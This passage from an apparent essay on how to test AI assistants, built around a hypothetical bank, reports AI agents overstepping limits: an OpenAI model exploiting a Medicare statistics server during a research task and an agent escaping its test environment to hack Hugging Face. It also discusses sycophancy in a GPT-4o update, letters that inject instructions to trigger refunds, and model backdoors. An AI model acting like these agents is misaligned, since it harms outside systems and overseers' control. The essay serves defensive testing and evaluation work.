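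If a model judges the assistant's replies, a person at the bank should also label a few hundred of them, including all the doubtful ones, and the report should give the model's false positives and false negatives. Before the firm describes an attack as sophisticated, it should send the plain request, without the attack, the same number of times and report how often that works. The bank can also split the testing days between a broad brief and a narrow one, then compare the findings.

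Researchers could learn from pentesters to judge an attack by what happened in the ledger instead of what the model wrote. They could also publish a list of what they didn't test, as a good pentest report does, so that nobody mistakes 520 requests in English for a general safety test. And they could study combinations of small weaknesses, which pentesters routinely look for and which a list of separate prompts can't contain.

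The main obstacle is access, since banks don't give universities their assistants. A bank could release a copy of its assistant with invented customers, a test ledger and slightly altered versions of its real refund rules. Researchers would get a realistic target, and before buying an automated tool, the bank would learn which ones can find a letter that triggers a payment.

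## Incident records compared with what testers look for

Testers choose their attacks partly from published lists of risks, so an inaccurate list can misdirect a whole engagement. The Top 10 for LLM Applications is one of the best-known lists. OWASP (2026) released its latest edition on 3 August 2026. It is the first edition to base its ranking on records of actual failures as well as practitioners' opinions, and the two sources differed sharply on prompt injection.

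### How OWASP ranked the risks

According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, OWASP's project leaders collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Classifiers picked out 6,639 with enough detail to sort. To rank the risks, the leaders gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one quarter to the records. They didn't want a single noisy year of data to outweigh the practitioners' judgment, but thought a quarter was enough to move a risk noticeably where the vote and the records differed widely.

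The ranks below come from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary.

| Risk | What it could look like at the bank | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A shop's letter makes the assistant pay a refund | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The assistant shows a customer someone else's statement | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The assistant has a tool it doesn't need, and does damage with it | 6 | 3 |
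| Supply chain | The rented model or a plug-in arrives compromised | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data that trains the model | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | One request sets off hours of expensive computation | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | The assistant wrongly says that a charge can't be disputed | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | A customer extracts the refund rules | 7 | 8 |
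| Vector and embedding weaknesses | An attacker manipulates the index behind the document search | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software runs the model's text without checking it | 5 | 10 |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners voted prompt injection first, but that it would have missed OWASP's top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incident count, which Invicti calls the widest gap in the list. Votes and incidents both supported a high rank for excessive agency.

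OWASP can't have taken a weighted average of the two ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh or lower by incidents, so its average would have been at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11, or 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure had about the same rank in both, so if that rank was second, its average would have been 2 and it would have come first. OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, and a large enough lead in the vote could then have kept prompt injection first.

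Incident records include both reported flaws and events that caused harm. An entry in a vulnerability database means that someone, often a researcher, found and reported a flaw, and often nobody was harmed. To that extent, the records reflect what testers look for as well as what goes wrong in use. These databases also mostly list flaws in products that many organisations use. If a letter can manipulate a bank's own assistant, no other company has anything to patch, so the flaw will probably never be listed.

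### Why the records contain few prompt injections

OWASP attributes the low counts of injection incidents to effective defences: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). Invicti also concludes that the low counts reflect successful defence rather than a shrinking risk.

This explanation could be true, but Herley's complaint about unfalsifiable claims applies to it, because records full of prompt injections would also have been a reason to rank the risk first. It needs evidence other than the count, and the available evidence is mixed. Anthropic's safeguards stopped every attack in its browsing test of Opus 5, yet participants in the larger Gray Swan competition beat all 22 models. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning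 to detect them. If so, the models' own resistance can't be the main reason for the low count, but limits around the models might be.

The bank could test the explanation by putting an undefended copy of its assistant online as a decoy, with fake money, and comparing the attacks on the copy with those on the real assistant. If the copy lost money to 200 injections a month while the real assistant blocked about as many, the real assistant's defences would be preventing losses. If the copy attracted only three, the more likely explanation would be that few people are trying. However, attackers may recognise the decoy, and nobody will write letters to a bank that has no customers.

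Victims may also fail to notice an attack. If a shop's letter triggers a refund, the ledger shows an ordinary $20 payment. To estimate how often this happens, the bank could have reviewers search a year of old letters without seeing which ones its fraud team had caught. Suppose the team caught 20 letters with hidden instructions, and the reviewers find 30, including six of the team's. The reviewers found 30% of the team's letters, so they probably found about 30% of all such letters. That puts the total at about 100. The two groups found 44 between them, so both missed about 56. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If both groups tend to catch the clumsiest letters, the true total is higher.

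Even when a company notices an injection, it may not tell anyone. A customer can see a chatbot's false answer and post a screenshot, and a journalist can understand it at once. This difference would make misinformation look more common, relative to prompt injection, than it is, just as it probably widened the mismatch that Piao and colleagues found between vendors' policies and 320 incidents. Confidential records, such as insurers' claims or compulsory reports to regulators, would help to measure the bias. If they contained a much larger share of injections than the public databases do, the public databases would be misleading. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026), an article about the risks of what agents are permitted to do, reports that Europe's newest reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 but is aimed elsewhere.

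Another possibility is that the records include injections under other names. Prompt injection is a cause, while sensitive information disclosure and misinformation are effects. If hidden text makes an assistant reveal a customer's statement, the report may describe only the leak, and a classifier will then file it under disclosure. This explanation is the easiest to check. People could reread a few hundred randomly chosen records and label cause and effect separately, marking the cause "unknown" where the report doesn't give one. If a large share of the causes were unknown, nobody could tell from these records how common injection is.

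Finally, practitioners may be worried about the wrong thing. If so, failures without an attacker really are more common, and testers miss them because they spend their time imitating attackers. The best evidence would be companies' test reports matched with their later incidents, showing whether the last test before each incident had covered it. Companies keep both confidential, so outsiders have to work from individual cases.

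Several of these explanations are probably true at once. The low count is therefore a poor reason for the bank to drop letters from its next test, particularly since its testers have already found one that works. The high count for misinformation is a better reason to add tests for it, because defences and underreporting can hide failures but can't create them, although publicity can exaggerate misinformation's share of the records.

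### An agent with an ordinary task

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia reached parts of a Medicare statistics service that, according to the government, were not public. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the service also offers public figures to anyone through an anonymous reporting interface. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI later told the agency that its model had found a way, without an account or password, to make the server run instructions sent through that interface.

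OpenAI and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disagree about the extent of the damage. OpenAI said the model accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Both said they had no evidence that it had accessed personal records.

Officials say the breach happened during a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Neither side has described an attacker. A normally scoped engagement would probably have missed this failure, because pentesters and red teams mostly supply hostile inputs and check whether the agent obeys them. To find it, they would have had to give the agent a harmless question, put the answer behind an imitation website with an exploitable flaw, and see whether the agent stopped at the public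 data.

If an agent oversteps in this way once in 100,000 research tasks, a test of several hundred tasks would almost certainly miss it, but a developer that runs millions of tasks should expect it to happen repeatedly.

An ordinary pentest of the portal would have had a much better chance of finding the flaw. Pentesters have looked for decades for web interfaces that run a stranger's instructions, and this one was open to the public. The incident was new because a program found the flaw and used it while looking up healthcare costs. OpenAI's testers had no authority to probe the portal, and the Australian agency's testers had no reason to examine OpenAI's agent.

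The bank's assistant could fail in a similar way. A customer asks about a joint payment, and the assistant finds that the document search accepts the other person's account number, so it looks up that person's statement too. The customer meant no harm, and the answer is correct and polite. The bank could test for this by deliberately weakening a permission in the test copy, running several thousand ordinary questions, and checking the search log for statements the assistant should not have opened.

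### A theft through a company's own AI tool

In October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (Reuters, in The Korea Times, 2026) gives Binance's account of the attack. The right-hand column below lists the kind of test that might have covered each step.

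| Date | What happened | Test that might have covered it |
|---|---|---|
| June | An employee on the wallet team downloaded a tampered internet tool | A simulated attack on staff computers |
| September | An engineer interviewed for a fictitious job, met its supposed chief executive online, and downloaded malicious code | A red team with permission to deceive staff |
| 20 October | The attacker used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems | A red team that starts from a compromised staff computer |
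| 29 October | The attackers moved 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five online wallets in four minutes | A red team whose goal is to move money |

A standard pentest of the AI tool would probably not have found this route. Testers of an internal tool would naturally treat employees as the users and outsiders as the attackers, but here the outsider was using an employee's computer. They could have spent two weeks trying to jailbreak the tool without checking what it would do for someone who appeared authorised. If the attacker fed the tool deceptive text, the step on 20 October was a prompt injection. If the tool just carried out requests from a trusted computer, its model may have worked as intended, and the flaw was in its permissions.

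A red-team engagement with a goal such as "move money out of a wallet" would have had a better chance, but not if the team had to begin from the outside. The real attackers worked from June to late October, and few clients would pay for a test that long. Security teams avoid this problem with an "assumed breach" test, in which the client gives the testers a working staff computer on the first day. The testers learn nothing about how hard it is to compromise the computer, but they can spend all their time on what the AI tool makes possible afterwards.

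Binance also says that it replaced the first employee's device and changed the credentials after the download in June, but the attackers got in again through another engineer. After the theft, it rebuilt systems and retired credentials connected to the affected engineers, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. The bank should therefore look at its clerks' computers, because someone who controls one could approve the assistant's recommendations for larger refunds. Its draft scope excluded the clerk's screen because staff hadn't agreed to take part.

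### Counts without a denominator

Both cases are more useful as proof that something can happen than as data on how often it does. Turning a count into a rate requires the number of systems or uses, which no public register contains. Suppose a database lists 40 prompt injections and 4,000 false answers. If the injections came from 20,000 agents that read strangers' documents, and the false answers from 20 million chatbots, then 0.2% of the agents and 0.02% of the chatbots had an incident. Prompt injection would be ten times as likely per system, despite having a hundredth as many records.

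Trends have the same weakness. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, a password-management company, told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools in 2024, and that agents were the norm by 2026. With more agents in use, we should expect more incidents involving them. If the number of agents tripled while their incidents doubled, incidents per agent would have fallen by a third. Excessive agency may still deserve its rise to third place, because total damage matters to society, but the rise doesn't show that individual agents have become more dangerous.

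A simple count also gives every record the same weight, so the Binance theft would count the same as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. An analyst could reasonably file the theft under excessive agency or supply chain, or leave it out as a conventional burglary that happened to involve an AI tool. The Medicare case could count as one incident or four, since Bot Mutiny reports that the model reached four government systems in June.

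Records can also arrive late. OpenAI discovered the June access only in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity after a separate incident in July. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reports that in the July incident, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face. If that incident hadn't prompted a review, the June access might still be unknown. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the access, and has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OWASP had published its list on 3 August, so its records couldn't have included the Medicare breach, a clear example of the risk that rose most in the top half of the list.

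Near misses hardly appear in incident records. Binance has published a rare figure, reporting that it detected and prevented 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026. If a database lists only thefts, readers can't distinguish Binance from an exchange that failed to stop the only attack it faced. But the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Binance counted, because a "prevented" threat could be a blocked email or an intruder caught just before reaching the wallets.

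### Using the records to plan a test

For the bank, incident records are most useful as a source of scenarios. The testers can take each documented failure, work out its equivalent in the bank's assistant, and check whether the scope permits them to try it. The bank should choose among the scenarios by how much each could cost, using its own figures, rather than by how often each appears in a database.

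OWASP recommends that developers build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model, rather than try to build a model that nobody can fool. Testers can check this directly by replacing the model with a program that always makes the worst permitted request, such as the largest automatic refund for every customer who asks. The refunds that get past the refund code and the fraud team show how much damage a fooled model could do, whether the cause was a thief's letter or an honest mistake. A few days of this testing would cover failures that the voters haven't thought of and the databases don't contain. It wouldn't measure how often those failures happen, or detect bad advice, which a model can give without using a tool.

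Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with OWASP's advice in principle but expects companies to respond by adding more gates and approval steps. In the ReversingLabs article, he argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because the agent generates it anew each time, and that companies should concentrate on detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. The Medicare breach supports part of his argument, since OpenAI took about two months to notice it. But the attackers emptied five of Binance's wallets in four minutes, before anyone could have investigated an alarm. The bank needs a firm limit on payments because they can't be undone, but it can rely more on quick detection for mistakes that it can correct with a phone call.

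Good detection would also give the bank the figures that public databases lack. Suppose the assistant handles 200,000 conversations in a month and the refund code rejects 30 requests that the model should not have made. Because the bank has counted both failures and uses, it can calculate a near-miss rate of 1.5 per 10,000 conversations. It can also read all 30 conversations to see how many involved an attacker, and tell its testers before they plan the next engagement.

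## Risks that probing can test and harms that appear only in use

Penetration testing suits some risks better than others. A two-week test could provide strong evidence about refunds at the bank, but it would miss the clerk who has stopped opening files. The bank's log of rejected refund requests doesn't record that clerk either, or the customer who followed bad advice.

### Four conditions for a good test

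Pentesters, red-teamers, scanners and bounty hunters all probe, meaning that they send inputs to a system and judge what it does. Probing tests a risk well when four conditions hold:

- Trigger: the tester's input can cause the failure.
- Timing: the failure shows before the test ends.
- Definition: someone can say what counts as a failure.
- Setting: the test shares the features of real use that matter for this failure.

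An undeserved refund meets all four conditions if the bank leaves the refund tool connected. A letter can cause one, the payment appears in seconds, the bank's rules define which refunds are undeserved, and the test copy runs the same refund code as the live service.

Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) emphasise definition most in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief based partly on fieldwork at the DEF CON exercise. They conclude that red teaming works poorly for "fairness" unless people first agree on a precise meaning. Participants in the exercise worked in 50-minute slots on 21 challenges that the organisers had fixed in advance. One was to extract a hidden credit card number, and more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,000 submissions succeeded. Another was to make a model assert that some group of people is less "valuable" than others, and people can disagree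 far more about whether a response does that than about whether a card number has leaked.

The table applies the conditions to eight risks at the bank.

| Risk | Condition in doubt | What a finding would mean | What a clean result would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer sees another's data | None, if the testers have two accounts | The assistant or its document search can leak data in this configuration | Leaks by the routes the testers tried are rare, within the bound that the number of attempts allows |
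| Unauthorised refund | None, if the refund tool is connected | The model and the refund code can together pay money that nobody is owed | Such payments are rare for the kinds of request the testers made |
| Runaway cost | Setting: the copy has few users and a daily message limit | One conversation can run up a bill of a known size | Single conversations are probably safe, but thousands at once may not be |
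| Hidden backdoor | Trigger: only its author knows the input | Someone probably tampered with the model or a plug-in | Almost nothing |
| Wrong advice | Definition and setting | The assistant can give this answer to this question | It answered the testers' questions acceptably, but customers may ask vaguer ones or misread the replies |
| Unequal treatment of groups | Definition: a single reply rarely shows it | Answers to matched questions differ between groups | Any difference is probably too small for the test to detect, for the groups it covered |
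| Over-reliance | Timing and setting | The assistant can make a wrong recommendation that looks convincing | Nothing about a clerk's habits after six months |
| Loss of human service | Trigger and timing | The assistant fails to pass on a customer who asks for a person | Nothing about how many staff the bank will keep |

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Suppose the trigger is an ordered pair of words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 100 million such pairs, so a scan that tries 10,000 of them has a one in 10,000 chance of finding the trigger. The bank would do better to check where the model and the plug-ins came from. It can also rely on the cap in its refund code.

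Testers can detect unequal treatment only by comparison. They could write each question in both standard English and dialect, then count the wrong answers to each version. If the assistant gets 5% wrong in standard English and 8% wrong in dialect, the bank needs about 1,060 questions in each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could use fewer if the same questions tend to get wrong answers in both versions. A pentester who tries a dozen questions in dialect and sees no rude answers has barely tested for unequal treatment.

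Some wrong advice is easier to identify than others. If the assistant misstates a fee, anyone can check the answer against the fee schedule, and the bank may have to pay for the mistake. Gillespie and colleagues note that Air Canada was liable in 2024 for an incorrect claim by its customer-support chatbot. If the assistant tells someone that a disputed payment "should be fine", the bank has to decide what the assistant should have said before anyone can judge the answer.

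Loss of human service is the harm a tester is least able to trigger, because it comes from a staffing decision. If the assistant handles 70% of questions, the bank might close half its phone lines. A customer who can't describe a problem in writing could then wait 50 minutes to speak to a person, even if every reply from the assistant was correct.

The bank can resolve some of these doubts by changing the test. It can add a second account at no cost, and a debt adviser can write down what an acceptable answer would contain. Finding out what customers and clerks do with the answers is much harder and requires researchers to study people.

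### When members of the public ask the questions

The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. LLMs come close to perfect scores on tests of medical knowledge, but the collaboration between people and LLMs failed when real people asked for advice, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World* reports that neither high benchmark scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how poorly people would do with the systems.

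The failure of the simulated patients matters for commercial testing because an automated red team could easily use a second model to play the customer. That model would probably write in full sentences and mention the relevant facts, while a real customer may leave out an important one or remember only the first line of a careful answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bank's customers mention the decisive detail 70% of the time, the assistant answers correctly 95% of the time when it has that detail, and customers correctly follow 70% of the correct answers. If a missing detail always leads to a bad outcome, only about 47% of customers do the right thing (0.7 × 0.95 × 0.7). A tester who always supplies the detail and grades only the reply would report 95% accuracy.

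The trial concerned medical decisions, so its results may not carry over to bank charges. Developers can also design an application to ask for missing details. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) describes a Google agent that asks about a patient's situation before it offers information and suggests questions for the doctor. In 866 conversations, 802 US adults used either one of two versions of this agent or a chatbot with minimal instructions. The agent's rate of alignment with the patient's health context was 98.9%, 8.5% higher than the chatbot's. Both used the same model, so a test of the model alone could not have predicted the difference.

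In the same study, clinicians' ratings and participants' own ratings were not significantly correlated, which is a reason for caution about relying on expert judges. Barr interprets this to mean that the two groups capture complementary aspects of quality. That is plausible, but the ratings may also have varied too little to show a correlation, since the 98.9% suggests that nearly every conversation scored well on some measure. The study ended before the appointment, and Barr leaves the effect on visits and health to later research.

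A debt adviser who approves the assistant's replies therefore can't say how customers will respond to them, and customers can be satisfied with advice that is wrong. The bank can also check its own records, a source that neither Oxford nor Google had. If the assistant tells 500 customers about a deadline for disputing a payment, the bank can count how many met it and compare them with customers who learned about the deadline from a clerk.

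### Four weeks with a chatbot

Some harms may take weeks to develop. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice and a more emotionally expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (anything, a daily personal question and a daily impersonal one). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which means excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

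After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, the researchers found that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent at the end than those who used text. The difference in loneliness was about 0.04 points or less on a scale from 1 to 4, and both advantages disappeared with longer daily use. Compared with people who could discuss anything, those who received personal questions were slightly lonelier at the end but less dependent on the chatbot.

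A red team would have struggled to find these differences because they were in the users rather than the replies. It could have read a thousand conversations in each mode without seeing a reply that broke a rule.

The trial also found that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more. This finding is weaker than the comparison of modes because participants chose how much time to spend with the chatbot. Someone who had a bad month might have both talked to the chatbot more and become lonelier, even if the chatbot had no effect. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, as did contact with other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

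Adjusting for time can also make voice look less harmful than it is. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day and people with text 4.35, so the mode itself probably affected how long they talked. If longer use causes harm, the adjustment removes the part of voice's harm that comes from longer use.

Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the five minutes required. The average was 5.32 minutes a day and the highest was under 28, so the trial provides only a hint about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Dependence was also first measured after a week of use, so any earlier change would be missing. The evidence about voice and text is fairly good, since almost a thousand people took part for a month. A bank can expect a study of over-reliance to cost more than a pentest and answer fewer questions.

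### NIST's three kinds of test

NIST ran a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) to compare probing and use on the same applications. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing: model testing to confirm what an application is supposed to do, red teaming to put it under stress, and field testing to see how people engage with it in regular use. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications.

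The tasks were harmless stand-ins for serious risks. An application that discussed television series had to avoid spoilers, which represented private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect users' diets, and a travel planner had to avoid stating falsehoods with confidence. The model tests used three to eight fixed prompts per task. Red-teamers tried to break the rules, while field testers planned a meal or a trip and stopped when they had what they needed.

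The full NIST (2025) report gives example scores from 0 to 10 for three applications. A higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns that scores for different applications can't be compared, but the highest score in each row came from a different kind of test. In these examples, an application's overall NIST score equals the highest of its three test scores, so a good red-team result can't offset a bad field test.

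The television guide scored worst with ordinary users, even though its risk score for revealing spoilers was 0. Its scores for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction were middling, possibly because it avoided spoilers by saying very little. NIST's rules counted withholding permitted information as a failure, and red-teamers could look for it, but someone who wants to know about the series would notice it more easily.

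The meal planner's high score in model testing is based on eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs. The user in these prompts is in turn vegetarian, short of money, allergic to nuts, interested in raw food and coeliac, and then asks about the missing cheese. Few people planning a barbecue would send this series of prompts, so the score may reflect the prompts more than the application.

Even for spoilers and recipes, people disagreed about what counted as a failure. In NIST's initial ratings, annotators found a broken rule in 185 cases, found none in 445, and couldn't decide in 111, which is a failure rate of 29% of the cases they decided. In the ratings NIST labels "calibrated", they found a broken rule in 49 cases and none in 218, or 18%. The two sets may cover different conversations, but a drop of that size suggests that the annotators' standard also affects the rate.

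ARIA's field tests use a more realistic setting but capture little of what happens after the session. Each tester took part in a single session, then answered a questionnaire about how likely they were to take the trip or cook the meal. People don't always do what they say they will, and the session ended before testers could find out whether the route existed. The programme has continued, and NIST published a manual for planning such evaluations in September 2026.

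### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how several kinds of test missed this flaw before the release.

| Check | What it showed | Why it did not stop the release |
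|---|---|---|
| Stored tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on trials by experts | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |
| Safety evaluations | Nothing that blocked the release | They focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
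| A trial with a small number of real users | The users seemed to like the new version | OpenAI took their approval as a reason to go ahead |

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

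The trial with real users had the most realistic setting of the four checks, but it relied on users' approval. People often like flattery, so their approval can't show whether a model flatters them too much. The training made this problem worse because the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also uses in its user trials. A model that learned to get more thumbs-up ratings would do well in such a trial whether or not it had become more useful.

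This case is not a clear example of a harm that appears only in use. Any user's message could trigger the behaviour, it was visible in single replies, and OpenAI's published principles already discouraged it. A fairly simple test could have detected it. Suppose testers had sent both versions the same messages from people describing rash plans, and the old version had endorsed 10% of the plans and the new one 25%. About 100 messages per version would have given them an 80% chance of detecting the change. OpenAI had research under way on related problems but had not put such a test into its release process.

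OpenAI says it uses red teams for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, but its account doesn't mention one for this update, so the problem isn't strictly a failure of red teaming. A conventional red team might have missed it anyway, because its members would have played attackers, and the people at risk were ordinary users who wanted advice.

No test of the replies could have measured their effect on people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a reaction too rare to appear in a small trial could have affected thousands of them.

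According to OpenAI's account, expert testers had sensed a problem, but they had only a feeling to set against favourable metrics. OpenAI now calls its decision to go ahead "the wrong call". It promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to let volunteers try some versions early. The first two changes address what went wrong. The third may be less useful, because people who volunteer to try a new chatbot could enjoy its flattery as much as the users in the earlier trial did.

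OpenAI also admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A test can therefore stop resembling real use even if neither the test nor the model changes. The same could happen at the bank if customers who used to ask about fees start asking whether they should borrow.

### The case against counting bad outputs

Critics from the social sciences think that red teaming tends to define social harms too narrowly. Testers turn each harm into a kind of text because a prompt can elicit text and a judge can mark it. One DEF CON challenge was to make a model claim a qualification, such as being a licensed therapist. The worry is presumably that people will rely on bad therapy. But a model can give someone terrible advice for months without claiming a licence, and a claim made as a joke may mislead nobody.

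The bank's risks could be defined too narrowly in the same way. "Customers who write in dialect get worse service" could become "the assistant insults people who write in dialect", and "clerks stop checking" could become "the assistant claims that it is never wrong". Testers could then report that the assistant does neither, without having examined either of the original harms.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) make the fullest version of this argument in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, which draws on 26 interviews and observations of three public events. In most of the exercises they describe, organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, ask them to elicit bad behaviour from a system, mainly by prompting it, and use the results to improve the model. Singh and colleagues consider this valuable but want testers also to examine the organisation that builds a model and the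 society that uses it. They compare this broader inquiry with research on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which looked for causes in people's normal routines. They also object that members of the public get to judge only finished systems, too late to influence what a company builds. *Organization Matters* similarly observes that the risk lists behind red teaming focus primarily on outputs.

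Gillespie and colleagues focus on who decides what counts as harm. They point to social media companies, which first relied on their own engineers and other employees to recognise harmful posts and often underestimated the harm to women and minorities. They argue that AI companies could repeat this mistake, and that these companies rarely explain how they choose which harms to test for.

Some of these conclusions are stated more confidently than the evidence supports. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, say their essay isn't based on a particular empirical study and acknowledge that outsiders have no clear view of which harms commercial red teams neglect. Friedler and colleagues relied heavily on a single event, where fixed challenges ruled out unexpected findings. A commercial team with a broad brief may do better. None of the critics counted how often red-team engagements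 missed harms that later affected users.

Still, the critics don't need such a count to be right about over-reliance or loss of human service, because those risks fail the timing condition however well the testers choose their prompts. Friedler and colleagues recommend that companies keep red teaming but combine it with impact assessments, external audits and public consultation, and that they set aside the means to fix problems before testing starts.

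### How far the replies succeed

One reply is that good red teams already test for more than hacking and slurs. Microsoft's report on red teaming more than 100 generative AI products includes five case studies, which cover traditional security, fairness and similar concerns, and psychosocial harms, which affect people's mental state and relationships. These cases refute the claim that red teams ignore such harms. They don't answer the deeper complaint if the team still has to infer the effect on a person from a reply on a screen, and one of the report's eight lessons is that harms of this sort are pervasive but difficult to measure. Because Microsoft chose the five cases from more than 100 products, they also can't show how often its teams looked for these harms.

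Another reply is to let the people at risk define the harm. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) describes a Microsoft project that began with hands-on tests and five workshops, attended by more than 100 disabled people. Contributors with disabilities could veto any category of harm they didn't find meaningful. The project produced twelve categories and 175 prompts, 81 of them ordinary questions and 94 adversarial. Kim and colleagues sent each prompt to three models, and two annotators from a pool of four, all with experience of disability, judged each of the 525 responses.

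They found failures that a filter for offensive language would miss. For example, when a blind person asks how to fry an egg, the model advises touching the hot pan. When someone who feels unsafe leaving home asks for everything that could go wrong outside, the model supplies a long list. Of the responses to ordinary questions, 13.9% were harmful, even though nobody had attacked the models. This is strong evidence that affected people can improve the choice of prompts. A standard pentest of the bank's assistant would be unlikely to include a blind customer.

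The study did not settle what counts as harm. The annotators disagreed on 143 of the responses, or 27%. Their average agreement beyond chance was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement, and for pity it was only 0.09. A fifth person, whom Kim and colleagues describe as having red-teaming expertise, then decided the disputed cases and labelled 57 of them harmful, which raised the overall harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6%. A single tester therefore decided what counted as harm to disabled people in the most contested cases, which is close to what the critics objected to. Publishing the disagreement might be better, because a company could then see which replies half of its reviewers found demeaning.

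Workshop participants came through a disability network for employees, so the workshops probably missed many people who are out of work. The annotators' experience covered mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision, but the benchmark also covers hearing and speech. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark can cover every experience of disability.

Taking part can also be unpleasant. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) examines how trying to elicit stereotypes about their own group harms and benefits people psychologically, and how they turn their experience into attack strategies. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative. The bank should at least pay customers who help it test for unequal treatment and let them stop at any point.

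Participation therefore helps a good deal with definition, and somewhat with setting, because the prompts come from people's lives. But the participants still judge replies, mostly one at a time, and nobody in DisaBench used a model for six months.

Majumdar and colleagues go furthest by proposing to test everything around the model. They divide a system's life into seven stages (inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement) and suggest questions for each. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and who might lose from the project. During design, it would challenge assumptions about how users behave, including whether they will rely too much on the system. During maintenance, it would check whether anyone is watching for a gradual decline in quality. They also want red teams to consider "second-order effects", such as changes in users'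 behaviour and in the workforce, which emerge only over time.

In principle, this method answers the critics almost completely, since it covers the clerk, the phone lines and the managers who decide on both. But nobody has yet shown that it works. The paper contains no trial of the method, which by its own account would require changes across whole organisations and tools that don't exist. The paper also stretches the term "red teaming" to cover much of what other people call impact assessment, user research and monitoring. That would be harmless if companies did all of this work, but a bank might pay for two weeks of prompt testing, call it red teaming, and let its readers assume that it had done the rest.

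If a red team of this kind asks in a meeting whether clerks will stop checking, and everyone present thinks not, the bank has learned only what those people think. Getting evidence requires measuring whether clerks do stop checking.

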